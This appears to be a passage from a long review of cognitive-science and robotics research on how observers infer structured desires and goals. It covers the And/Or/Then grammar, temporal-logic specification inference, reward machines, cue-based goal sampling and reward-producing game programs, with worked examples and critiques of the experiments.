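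In his thesis, Velez-Ginorio calls the grid a simplistic stand-in for the decisions people face. He also worries more generally that studying only behaviour, as he does, will never reveal how people work. He argues that we would never understand laptops found in nature that way. In his view, many theories of desire and action make commitments too weak for any experiment to refute, and progress may depend on deriving predictions about the brain.

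The flat list supports part of this worry, since it is a different mechanism that produces identical ratings. But behaviour may still distinguish the two mechanisms, because they produce the same ratings only when somebody has copied the grammar's desires and priors into the list. Experiments can look for predictions that the grammar makes but the list would make only if the researcher added them by hand.

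### Experiments that could test the grammar

One approach is to compare rival sets of operators, as Piantadosi and colleagues did for concepts. They note that most researchers assume what the basic parts of a mental language are without testing them.

The same method would work for desires. Researchers could fit two versions of Act to the same ratings, one with And as a basic operator and one that builds it from Or and Then, and see which version predicts the ratings better. They could also add an operator for "exactly one of these" or "all of these in any order" and test whether people need less evidence to infer the desires that the new operator makes shorter to express.

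In *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2023) simulated participants who each learned categories using a known set of logical operators. They then tested whether an experimenter could identify those operators from a participant's answers alone. In principle this was possible for the vast majority of operator sets, but success depended heavily on the experimental design.

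According to slides by Szymanik, the objects had four properties, which allow 16 kinds of object and 65,536 possible categories. The researchers compared 358 languages, varied the number of participants from one to 250 and the number of examples from one to 15, and ran 25,776 simulated experiments. Languages were easier to identify with more participants, with fewer operators, and when participants more strongly preferred simple rules.

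The simplicity preference has an effect for the same reason that the flat list is a problem. If people had no preference for short expressions, two languages that could express the same categories would make identical predictions, and no amount of data could distinguish them. The stronger the preference, the more the choice of operators affects people's answers. These simulations assume that every participant uses one of the languages on the experimenter's list, so they show what an experiment could reveal under favourable conditions. A similar simulation with 19 displays, three options and about 30 participants would show whether the existing design could have identified the operators people use for desires.

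New combinations of familiar parts would test the grammar more directly. For example, two agents could each start at the centre of a triangle with A, B and C at its corners, so that the distance is the same for all six orders of visiting them. One agent visits them in the order A-B-C on some days and A-C-B on others. The other alternates between A-B-C and C-B-A. Each agent uses two of the six orders, so their desires are equally simple when measured by the number of behaviours they allow.

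The expression "A then (B and C)" covers the first agent's two orders and has a length of 5, counting operators and places as before. The second agent's expression has to list both orders in full, "(A then B then C) or (C then B then A)", so its length is 11. With λ at 2, the longer expression's prior is about 163,000 times lower.

An observer could also suppose that either agent wants all three places in any order. If that desire has a length of 5 and permits all six orders, while the narrower desire permits only two, each day's path is three times as likely under the narrower desire. For the first agent, the narrower desire is therefore nine times as probable after two days that show both orders. For the second agent, the narrower desire has a much lower prior probability, so it becomes the more probable of the two only on the eleventh day.

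A flat list that gave equal priors to desires with equal numbers of intentions would predict no difference between the two agents. If people identified the first agent's desire in a couple of days and needed much longer for the second, that would be evidence for a language in which the first desire is shorter. If they were equally quick with both, that would count against the grammar of And, Or and Then. A grammar with an operator for "in either direction" might still work, because it could describe the second agent's behaviour briefly as "A, B, C in either direction".

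The same design could test whether people use a desire they have inferred to predict behaviour they have not seen. After participants learn what the first agent wants, the researchers could close the road to B, open a fourth place, D, and tell participants that the agent likes D just as much as B. Participants who represent the desire as "A then (B and C)" can replace B with D and predict both A-D-C and A-C-D, whereas those who have only memorised the two routes, neither of which includes D, would need a further rule for replacing one place with another.

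## From 2018: inference over temporal formulas and open-ended goals

The 2017 model can infer a desire only if the desire can be expressed with And, Or and Then and is short enough to be on the model's list. Two later lines of work each addressed one of these limits. Researchers in robotics and control used temporal logic, which can describe many more kinds of task, and tried to infer a task from demonstrations. Cognitive scientists kept goals simpler and asked how an observer thinks of the right one among hundreds.

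### A logic of sequences

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is a record of the basic facts that hold at each step, such as "she is at A". Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators for time:

- X p ("next") means that p is true at the next step.
- F p ("eventually") means that p is true now or at some later step.
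- G p ("always") means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") means that q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

"Eventually A, and after it C" is written F(A and F C). The formula is true if the person is at A at some step and at C at a later step. It is false if she goes to C, then to A, and stops there.

The formula F(A and F C) is looser than "A then C" in the 2017 grammar. Somebody who visits C, then A, then C again satisfies it, because her second visit to C comes after A. The formula (not C) U A rules out a visit to C before A but doesn't require her to go to C afterwards. Expressing the strict desire therefore requires both (not C) U A and F C.

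The desire "B and (A then C)" becomes F B and F(A and F C). If she makes her stops in the order A-B-C, the first half is true because she reaches B, and the second half is true because she reaches A and later C. Each half is a separate test of the whole trace, so B can fall between A and C. The orders B-A-C and A-C-B also satisfy the formula, but the three orders with C before A don't. LTL therefore includes the interleaved order A-B-C, which Act leaves out.

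It can also express desires that the 2017 grammar cannot. For example, reaching the office without passing the bakery is F office and G(not bakery), and keeping the house warm is G warm.

However, a formula, like the test in the prior-only model, only separates the traces that satisfy it from those that don't. It contains nothing about effort, so an observer needs another way to judge how probable a trace is.

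### Automata that track progress

A planner can use a formula after converting it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them as events occur. A reward machine is an automaton that also gives a reward at each move. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call the machine's states "nodes", to distinguish them from the states of the MDP. The machine for F(A and F C) needs three:

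| Node | At A | At C | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: A still to do | Move to 1, no reward | Stay | Stay |
| 1: C still to do | Stay | Move to 2, reward of 10 | Stay |
| 2: Finished | Stay | Stay | Stay |

If someone visits C, then A, then C again, the machine stays at node 0 on the first visit to C, moves to node 1 at A, and gives the reward on the second visit to C.

The planner treats each square-node pair as one state. A 16-square map with this machine has 48 such states. The reward is Markovian again in this larger MDP. The node is the same kind of progress record that Bacchus and colleagues derived from statements about the past.

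For "B and (A then C)", the planner can run this machine alongside a two-node machine for B. Together they have six combinations of nodes, and the reward comes when both have finished. Either machine can advance at any time, so the planner needs no separate rule for interleaving B with A and C.

### Learning a task from demonstrations

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) wanted a computer to learn how to tell whether a task has been done correctly from examples of acceptable performances. Like Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, they used Bayes' rule with a prior over structured expressions.

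There are too many LTL formulas to search, so the researchers considered only those that join three kinds of clause with "and". An "always" clause requires a fact to hold throughout, such as keeping one's wrists away from a centrepiece. An "eventually" clause requires a subtask, such as putting the bowl in its place, whenever the setting calls for it. An order clause, such as (not bowl) U plate, forbids finishing one subtask before another. The researchers supplied the possible facts and subtasks, and the program inferred which clauses belonged to the task.

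The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. For the order clauses, the researchers wrote three small programs that generate orderings at random:

- The first puts all the subtasks in one sequence.
- The second shuffles them and divides them into chains, starting a new chain after each subtask with probability 0.3. Order matters within a chain but not between chains.
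- The third arranges them in branching trees. Each subtask must come before everything below it, but separate branches can proceed in any order.

With three subtasks, the second program produces a single chain with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Six possible orders share this probability equally, so each has a probability of about 0.08. The program leaves all three subtasks unordered with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A particular strict order therefore has nearly the same prior probability as no order. A plain length penalty similarly gives "A then C" and "A and C" the same prior.

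The likelihood depends on the number of clauses. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false, which Shah and colleagues treat as equally likely, so a demonstration would satisfy every clause by chance with probability 1/2ᴺ. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas, the one with more clauses has the higher likelihood, by a factor of 2 for each extra clause.

For two objects at equal distances, this agrees with the 2017 model: each demonstration in the same order doubles the odds that the order matters. With more objects, it overstates the evidence. A fixed order of three subtasks needs three order clauses, which gives a factor of 8, although only six orders are possible. For five subtasks, the factor is 1,024, although only 120 orders are possible. The error arises because the clauses are not independent. If the plate comes before the saucer and the saucer before the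 cup, the plate must come before the cup.

The likelihood also ignores the layout of the room. Putting the plate down first counts as equally strong evidence of a rule whether the plate was beside the demonstrator or he had to cross the room to fetch it. Shah and colleagues chose this likelihood so that they could use it without knowing how the demonstrators move or plan, but it discards the information about effort that mattered so much in the experiments with unfinished paths.

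They compared it with a likelihood that depends only on whether the demonstration satisfies the formula, much as in the prior-only model. That version favoured simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but left out much of the task, while counting clauses recovered the complete task better.

In one simulated test, an agent had to visit places 1, 3 and 5 in that order and places 2 and 4 at any time, while avoiding threats. When all five places are accessible, 20 orders meet this requirement, but Act's And would allow only four of them. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors that could express it.

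To test their method on real behaviour, Shah and colleagues had six people set a dinner table in four arrangements, using up to eight pieces. Motion capture tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists over 71 demonstrations. Some arrangements stacked a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl, so these had to be placed in that order. The inferred formulas were more than 90 per cent similar to the true one, measured as the number of clauses the two share divided by the number in either.

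With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an extra order clause requiring the fork to come before the spoon. The task did not require this, but 67 of the 71 demonstrations happened to satisfy it. If the true formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the stack), the extra clause lowers the similarity to 12/13, or about 0.92.

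The 2018 paper reports that the prior with separate chains identified the true formula in all cases. A later version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), makes the more cautious claim that the true formula was always among the five most probable.

These tests measure how well a model recovers the true task, which can differ from how well it agrees with human observers, as the fork shows. Someone who saw 67 of the 71 demonstrations fit this order might well conclude that the order mattered. If so, a model of human observers should make the same mistake, but the mistake lowers its score on these tests.

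The three kinds of clause also cover only part of what LTL can express. They allow interleaving and things to avoid, but not a choice between subtasks, so they cannot represent a desire for either tea or coffee. This restriction keeps the search manageable. Sampling took an average of 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. A rival method that tried shorter formulas before longer ones, as the 2017 model does, had not finished after 24 hours when the researchers allowed it five clauses.

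### Reward machines and noisy records, 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to recover the automaton itself. In the earlier example with A on the left and C on the right, the woman steps left from her starting square before visiting A and right from it afterwards. An observer can conclude that she is at a different node of the automaton each time, since otherwise she would step the same way.

Shehab and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It collects pairs of histories after which an agent behaves differently in the same square, then searches for the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in every pair to different nodes. They prove that the algorithm can recover the true machine, or an equivalent one, given the agent's action probabilities after every history up to some long enough finite length.

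Two machines are "equivalent" if they lead to the same behaviour in that environment. If the only route to C passes through A, a machine for "A then C" and a machine for "C" can be equivalent, and no amount of data from that map will distinguish them. The old problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour therefore remains, but the proof shows exactly which machines an observer could confuse.

The algorithm needs labels that specify which squares count as A and which as C. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove this requirement in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* by inferring the labels along with the machine. A history of n × k² steps is then sufficient even in the worst case, where n is the number of squares and k is the largest number of nodes the machine might have. For a patrol of four rooms on a 16-square grid, with at most four nodes, this is 16 × 4² =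 256 steps. To reduce the data needed, a second version of the method requests continuations of selected paths instead of collecting every path of a given length.

Both proofs assume that the agent acts optimally, apart from a controlled amount of randomness, and that the observer knows the probability of each action after each history. In practice, the observer would have to estimate these probabilities from many trajectories, whereas people in the 2017 experiment drew conclusions from one or two.

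Records of behaviour can also contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) looks for the shortest LTL formula that separates good traces from bad ones when a sensor may have misreported some facts. The method replaces each trace with a group of possible traces that differ from it in at most a few facts. The formula must correctly classify at least one trace in each group, except in a permitted share of groups. For a trace with two steps and two facts at each step, allowing one misreported fact gives a group of five traces.

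In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four versions, the method learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. This reverses the rule and omits the heat and the delay. Six other tests used common LTL patterns. The learned formulas were often closer to the true ones than an earlier method's were, but none of the ten matched exactly. Fahim and colleagues used artificial traces and call their results preliminary.

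Inference over temporal formulas thus has good guarantees under ideal conditions but much weaker results with a few noisy traces. The 2025 and 2026 work again measures success by whether a known formula or machine is recovered. This is the right measure for a robot that has to learn a task, but it provides no evidence about the desires people attribute to one another. The small experiments with And, Or and Then remain more informative on that question, even though LTL is the richer language.

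### Goals as conditions, and planners that fail

The second line of work began by changing the planner. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a condition on the state of the world, such as having the blue gem. Many states can satisfy the same condition, and the agent can reach them by different routes.

In their model, the agent examines a limited number of possible future states, carries out a partial plan towards a promising one, and then plans again, so it may walk into a dead end. In one maze, an agent uses its only key on the first of the doors that guard a blue gem, although it needed to collect two more keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but an observer can still see what it was trying to do.

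The observer keeps a set of weighted guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each step, it lowers the weights of the guesses that predicted the step badly. It extends a guessed plan only when that plan runs out, so it never needs to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

In a pilot study, eight people inferred goals from ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgments, compared with 0.51 for a model in which the agent knows the best route but makes random errors in single steps. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people expect others to plan badly as well as to make errors in single steps.

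The domains had between three and 20 goals, all listed in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest using probabilistic grammars or programs to represent the endless and structured goals that people attribute to each other.

### How an observer thinks of the right goal

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* keeps the limited planner but drops the short list of possible goals. In the block-stacking task, the available letters could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. Planning for every word after every move would take a long time, and people plainly don't do it.

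*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* proposes that people use cues to think of possible goals. They know which subgoals tend to go together, so when somebody boils a kettle, tea comes to mind. In the block task, the subgoals are parts of words, which the observer completes. If the agent has put I on top of NK, the observer may think of "pink".

The model generates such guesses with a program that has learned which letters usually follow one another. It first tries to complete the tower that the agent has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the model considers whether the agent moved a block to get at one underneath. Otherwise, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look more like words.

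Cues alone can be misleading. Suppose the agent now puts T on top of P. "Pink" is still a natural completion of INK, but an agent who wanted to spell it would have to remove the T. If this adds four moves to the shortest plan, softmax choice with β = 1 makes the action about 55 (e⁴) times less probable than the best action. The model therefore favours words that explain the move over "pink".

After each action, the model goes through the following steps:

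1. It proposes N new goals from the cues.
2. It simulates how an agent would plan for each new goal, and gives the goal a weight: its prior times the probability of all the actions so far, divided by the probability that the cues would suggest it.
3. It multiplies the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest action.
4. It draws N guesses from the combined set in proportion to their weights, and merges any duplicates.

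The division in the second step keeps a goal from gaining support just because the cues suggest it often. Suppose two words have a prior of 0.02 and explain the actions equally well, but the cues suggest the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. The first comes up four times as often, but each of its samples has a weight proportional to 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05, while each sample of the second has a weight proportional to 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. Over many samples, the two words receive equal support. With only two samples, the second word often won't come up, and the correction can only reweight words that were sampled.

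### What people guessed

The researchers designed 16 scenarios of four kinds. In the first, completing the visible letters was enough to guess the word. In the second, the agent's moves would have been irrational if some of the natural completions were the goal. The third, "garden path" scenarios, began with moves that suggested a plausible but wrong word. The fourth had long or uncommon words as goals. Each of the 100 participants saw eight scenarios.

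Two comparison models each lack one part of the full model. The exact model has the same prior and planner but considers every possible word from the start. The cue-only model proposes words without checking whether they explain the agent's earlier moves.

The overlap score is 1 when two distributions of guesses are identical. Compared with people, the full model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of samples, while the exact model scored 0.31 and the cue-only model between 0.30 and 0.32. The full model matched people most closely with two samples, which also best reproduced how much their guesses varied. This fits the suggestion by Goodman and colleagues that each person holds only one or a few hypotheses.

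The differences in overall score are small, and the researchers fitted several of the model's settings to these same answers. The score depends most on the choice of cues. When the model picked a tower to complete at random instead of starting with the latest one, its score with two samples fell to 0.29, below the exact model's. The results therefore support one particular set of cues more than the general idea that people use cues.

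Individual scenarios give clearer evidence. In one, the agent puts M on top of F, which makes little sense if the word is "make" or "fake". People and both models with a planner switched to "take", but the cue-only model did not. In all the scenarios with irrational completions, people were considerably more accurate than the cue-only model. People evidently consider whether a goal would explain the agent's moves.

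The full and exact models behave differently in the "chump" scenario. The researchers arranged the moves to suggest "jump" and "hump", and most people did not think of "chump" until the last move. The full model with two samples usually missed it too. The exact model gave it a noticeable probability two moves earlier, despite its low prior. Since the two models share their prior and planner, difficulty thinking of the word explains people's delay better than a belief that it was unlikely.

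The researchers excluded 36 of the 800 responses because the participant never updated their guesses, and 139 because the participant added guesses but never removed any. They treated this as a failure to follow instructions, which is reasonable because wrong guesses reduced the bonus. But the model also predicts that people will remove guesses that no longer fit, so the exclusions may make people look more like the model than they were.

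The following table compares the methods' speed and accuracy under the faster of two planner settings. Accuracy is the average probability that a method gave to the true word.

| Method | Samples | Seconds per action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every word | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Cues and planner | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Cues and planner | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 |
| Cues only | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.145 |

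The full model with two samples was about 90 times as fast as the exact model and slightly more accurate. An approximation can be more accurate because exact inference is only as good as its prior, and the cues probably pointed towards the words in these scenarios more often than the prior did. However, accuracy varied more with so few samples, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for two samples and 0.07 for 20.

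The model also revises its guesses more readily than people do. In the garden-path scenarios, people held on to misleading guesses longer than the model versions with many samples, which propose new goals after every move. The researchers suggest that people look for new hypotheses only when they need them, and that they may forget earlier moves.

### Cues and structured desires

This second line of work has the two things the 2017 model most lacks, a search that doesn't grow with the number of possible goals and evidence from people who had to think of the goals themselves. But its goals have less structure. Each goal is a word, represented as a set of conditions that must all hold at the end, such as P on I and I on N. This covers And, and it allows interleaving because only the final arrangement matters. It doesn't cover wanting one thing before another when the end result is the same,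 and the experiment included no goals with alternatives.

Cues could still shorten the search for structured desires. An observer who has seen a woman visit A and then C could start by using the planner to filter the few short expressions that contain A and C, instead of going through the whole list. This should work fairly well for And and Then, because the things a person wants under those operators eventually appear in her behaviour.

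"Or" is harder to infer. If she went to A but would have accepted B instead, nothing about her visit points to B. The observer would need to know that people substitute A and B for each other, as they do tea and coffee. Statistics on which subgoals occur together would not show this, because someone who has had tea usually doesn't then have coffee.

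## Goals people invent, written as programs that return a score

In the work described so far, researchers chose the goals an agent could have: places on a map, the pieces of a dinner setting, or the words a set of blocks could spell. People also invent their own goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They asked people to invent goals, then wrote each one as a reward-producing program, which takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns a score.

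### Games for a virtual bedroom

Participants explored a three-dimensional simulation of a child's bedroom that contained balls, blocks, a bin, furniture and small objects. Their task was to invent a one-player game using only what was in the room. They described the game in ordinary English, with separate boxes for any preparation, the play and the scoring. They could then play the game and revise it. Davidson, Gureckis and Lake first described this task in *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (2022).

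For the 2025 paper, the researchers contacted 192 people through Prolific, a research recruitment website. They kept 98 games after removing duplicates and games that broke the rules, were unclear or were too complicated to model. In one game, the player builds a tower from five kinds of block in a fixed order and earns 10 points for each one. In another, she throws a ball at a wall and earns a point each time she catches or touches it afterwards.

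The researchers translated the games into programs by hand and counted the patterns in them, ignoring which object filled each role. They found 126 different patterns. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, while half of the patterns appeared only once. People therefore seem to build games mostly from a few familiar parts and add some unusual ones, much as we would expect if goals came from a grammar. But the researchers revised their programming language as they translated, so the counts partly reflect their choices about what to treat as one pattern.

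Recordings of the participants playing their own games provide a check on the translations. In 56 of the 98 games, the inventor's play satisfied every part of the program, and in 86 it satisfied at least one part. The remaining failures are hard to interpret, because a participant may have missed the bin or not tried very hard.

### A throwing game, line by line

Every program has a section that describes what to look for in the player's behaviour and a section that computes a score from it. A program may also specify how to prepare the room and when the game ends. The language's term for each thing to look for is "preference", although it is closer to an event that counts towards the score.

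The supplement to the 2024 preprint of *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* includes a preference for throwing a ball into a bin while standing on a rug. The last line of the table below completes the game with a simple scoring rule.

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(preference throwInBin` | The name of the event is "throwInBin". |
| `(exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)` | It involves some ball, b, and some six-sided bin, h. |
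| `(then` | The next three lines must hold one after another, without a gap. |
| `(once (and (on rug agent) (agent_holds ?b)))` | At one moment, the player is on the rug and holding the ball. |
| `(hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))` | After that, the ball keeps moving and she is not holding it. |
| `(once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b))))))` | At the next moment, the ball is still and inside the bin. |
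| `(:scoring (count throwInBin))` | She earns one point each time this happens. |

A ball that bounces off the wall into the bin counts, because it is still moving when it bounces. If it comes to rest on the floor, the throw doesn't count. Carrying the ball to the bin and dropping it in counts only if the player is on the rug when she lets go. She may step off the rug while the ball is in the air, since the middle line constrains only the ball.

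"Then" is stricter here than in the 2017 grammar, where "A then C" specifies only the order of the subgoals. Davidson and colleagues show how to translate their temporal operators into LTL, but they found their own notation more convenient.

The language also has two operators that Velez-Ginorio and colleagues thought people probably use but left out of their grammar. "Not" appears twice in the throwing game. "Exists" serves as "any", so a program can express a desire for any ball without listing every ball with Or.

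Scoring rules can count the same events in different ways. Suppose a player throws a red ball into the bin twice and a blue ball once. Counting every success gives 3, counting each different ball gives 2, and counting only whether she succeeded gives 1. One participant awarded 10 points for each different object thrown into the bin, so this player would earn 20. Rules can also add, subtract and multiply such counts, or use the time taken.

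### Why the grammar was not enough

The language has a probabilistic context-free grammar, and the researchers set the rule probabilities by counting how often each rule occurred in the 98 human games. They drew more than six million programs from this grammar, and only 11 passed a basic coherence check that all 98 human games pass. The check requires, for example, that a program use every variable it defines.

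Because the grammar's rules ignore context, it can generate "in" followed by two objects that don't fit one inside the other, such as a bin inside a ball. It also can't capture that people tend to throw balls and stack blocks. Some participants invented games with thrown blocks, but none asked players to stack balls.

The 2017 grammar avoids this difficulty because it has few parts. Any of its places can fill any position in an expression, and the result is still a desire someone could carry out. A grammar of everyday desires would include many more kinds of object and event, and its rule probabilities alone would probably make a poor prior.

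Davidson and colleagues therefore learned a separate measure of how human-like a program is. For each human game, they made 1,024 corrupted copies by deleting a random part of the program and replacing it with one generated from the grammar. A corrupted version of the throwing game might require the ball to end up inside the rug. They described every program with 89 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and learned a weight for each. A program's fitness, f, is the weighted sum of its features.

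Training adjusts the weights to raise this quantity for each human game:

exp(f(human)) / [exp(f(human)) + Σ exp(f(corrupted))]

This is softmax choice with τ at 1, where the options are the human game and 1,024 corrupted copies. If the human game's fitness is 3 points higher than each copy's, the probability of picking it is only about 2 per cent. If it is 10 points higher, the probability is about 96 per cent.

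Some features measure how typical a sequence of symbols is of human games. Others check whether the parts of a game refer to the same objects. Two features estimate whether a condition is physically possible by checking whether any participant satisfied it in the recordings of play. When the researchers removed these two, the share of generated games in which every part had been satisfied by at least one participant fell from 76 to 29 per cent.

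The games with the highest fitness were simple throwing games. In the preprint, the researchers suggest this is because longer programs have more chances to go wrong and because throwing games were common in the sample. They did not impose a simplicity prior, although some of the features measure program size. They leave open whether adding a length penalty would produce more human-like goals.

### Searching for varied games and rating them

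The researchers used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program found so far in each of many niches, because searching only for the highest fitness would produce many versions of the same throwing game. They defined 2,000 niches by the number of events in a game, how many of those events resembled each of nine examples, and whether the game needed preparation.

The search begins with random programs from the grammar and then repeats three steps:

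1. It picks a program from one of the niches.
2. It changes the program, for example by growing a new part or swapping a part with another program.
3. It keeps the result if the niche where it belongs is empty or holds a program of lower fitness.

The search filled all 2,000 niches, while the same number of candidates drawn from the grammar alone filled 251. When the researchers removed the step that swaps parts between programs, fitness fell sharply. This suggests that recombining parts of existing goals is an effective way to find new ones, at least for this algorithm. These results are weaker evidence that people invent goals this way, because each participant contributed only one game, so the researchers could not see whether individuals reuse parts of their own games.

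The 98 human games occupied only 47 of the niches. In a test of the generated games, 100 new participants rated 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same niches, and 30 generated games from niches without a human game. GPT-4, a language model, translated all the programs into English, including the human ones, so that differences in wording would not reveal which games were generated. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

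| Question | Human games | Generated, same niches | Generated, new niches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the human games and the generated games from the same niches on any of seven questions. The generated games were also not copies of the human games. For each of the 30 pairs of human and generated games, the researchers collected the recordings of play that satisfied part of either game. More than half of these recordings satisfied part of both games in only seven pairs.

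However, the absence of a significant difference does not show that the two sets are equally human-like, because raters agreed so little that their ratings could easily hide a modest difference. Their agreement on human-likeness was 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The human games averaged only 2.81, slightly below the point labelled "moderately human-like", perhaps because GPT-4's rewriting removed much of what made them sound human.

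The games from new niches did worse even though the researchers had excluded the ten with the lowest fitness. In one game from a new niche, players had to throw golf balls into a bin but lost four points for each ball that landed there. The model has learned to produce convincing variations on the kinds of game people invented, but it is less reliable when it moves further from them, and new niches make up nearly 98 per cent of the total.

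### Creating a goal and attributing one

These results are about the goals people create. The raters read descriptions of games and did not infer a game from watching someone play, so their ratings do not test whether observers represent other people's goals as programs.

The two abilities could differ considerably. A woman might invent a game that awards 10 points for each different ball in the bin and ends after three throws. Someone watching her would probably say she was trying to get balls into the bin, and might never consider the scoring or the three-throw limit. The experiment also asked for playful goals, which people may choose because they are unusual or difficult, whereas someone who wants breakfast has no reason to make getting it difficult.

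The goals people invent could still improve a model of goal attribution, because a sensible observer's prior should reflect how often people have each goal. Davidson and colleagues propose using their programs as a prior for goal inference. The fitness measure ranks programs, but it would first have to be converted into a probability distribution over them. The observer would also need a planner for the bedroom, where a player can move freely and handle dozens of objects.

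### A game with one decision

*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, a second 2025 study by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, made planning much easier. Participants launched a ball across a flat scene in the style of the video game Angry Birds. They chose only the power and angle of each shot, and a physics simulation determined the rest. The scenes contained objects such as bins, conveyor belts, and portals that moved the ball elsewhere.

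Participants saw five layouts, each in a full version or one with fewer objects. For each layout, they explored for at least 30 seconds and invented a goal. They described the goal in words, assigned points to particular outcomes and recorded at least six attempts at it. 107 people submitted goals. The researchers excluded 20 who had not meaningfully tried to follow the instructions, leaving 394 goals. A language model translated the goals into draft programs, which the researchers checked and corrected.

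The programs describe events with three temporal operators:

- "Once" means that a condition is true at some point while the ball is in flight, such as the ball hitting a portal. (In the bedroom language, it describes a single moment within a sequence.)
- "At-end" means that a condition is true when everything has come to rest, such as the ball being in a bin.
- "Then" means that several conditions hold in sequence after the launch.

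One participant wanted to send the ball over the conveyors and into the top bin. Clearing the conveyors without hitting the portal earned 5 points, landing in the bin earned 10, and hitting the portal lost 5. A shot that cleared the conveyors, avoided the portal and landed in the bin would score 15. A shot that reached the bin through the portal would score 5, and one that hit the portal and then missed the bin would score −5.

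### From scores to an inferred goal

The inference test used the 354 goals with at least six recorded shots, at least two of which had non-zero scores. The task was to identify a participant's goal from her shots, given a short list of goals that people had invented for the same layout.

With 100 levels of power and 360 whole-degree angles, there are 36,000 possible shots. The researchers simulated all of them and used each program to score the results. A perfect player would choose only the highest-scoring shots, but real players miss, so the method also has to give some credit to near misses.

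It does this by smoothing the scores, replacing each one with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose only the angle varies, and a shot at 45 degrees scores 10 while every other shot scores 0. With the amount of smoothing the researchers fitted, 45 degrees gets about 4.2, 44 and 46 degrees get 2.4 each, and 43 and 47 degrees get about 0.5 each.

A softmax rule with a fitted temperature of 1.243 then turns the smoothed scores into choice probabilities. In this example, ignoring a step that normalises the scores, a shot at 45 degrees is about 29 times as probable as one far from that angle, and a shot at 44 degrees is about seven times as probable. Without the smoothing, a miss by one degree would be no more probable than a miss by 90.

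Finally, the method multiplies the probabilities of the participant's shots under each candidate goal:

P(shots | goal) = P(shot 1 | goal) × P(shot 2 | goal) × …

The method picks the goal with the largest product. Davidson and colleagues tested it on random sets of two to eight goals, where chance accuracy falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent as the set grows. Its accuracy was above chance for every set size and, with four goals to choose from, in each of the ten versions of the layouts. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept that is far from perfect.

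Their fit statistics give a rough measure of how much a single shot reveals about the player's goal. On 53 goals they had not used to fit the method, the average log probability of a participant's shot was about −9.61. If these are natural logarithms, the method gave a typical shot about 2.4 times the probability it would have if the player had fired at random. Six such shots would favour the right goal by nearly 200 to one over a goal that made every shot equally probable. But goals for the same layout often reward the same bins, so the real alternatives are much harder to rule out.

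The method has no prior over goals, so a long list of conditions starts out no less plausible than "land in the bin". Like the 2017 model, it can still favour a narrower goal, because a goal that rewards fewer shots can make each rewarded shot more probable.

The researchers also supply the candidates, so the method never has to construct a program that would explain the shots, which is the problem open-ended goal inference tries to solve. Davidson and colleagues leave that problem, and learning a prior from their collection of goals, to future work.

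The method also assumes that every shot is an attempt at the best score. A participant might deliberately hit the portal to show that doing so loses 5 points. Someone watching might see that she is explaining the rules, but the method would count the shot as evidence against her own goal.

Most importantly for the study of theory of mind, the researchers did not compare the method with human observers. The method's target was the goal a participant had actually invented, which can differ from the goal others would attribute to her. If two people invented nearly the same goal for a layout, nobody could reliably tell which of them had produced a set of shots. Showing new participants the same shots and lists of goals would reveal how accurate people are and whether they make the same mistakes as the method.

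### Partial credit and bonuses

Goals with points can reward some successful outcomes more than others, which the single completion reward of the 2017 model cannot do. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and a 2-point bonus for breaking a box. The following table compares the participant's scores for one box with two desires from the 2017 grammar, each with a completion reward of 10.

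| Outcome | Points in the game | Basket and box | Basket or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Box only | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

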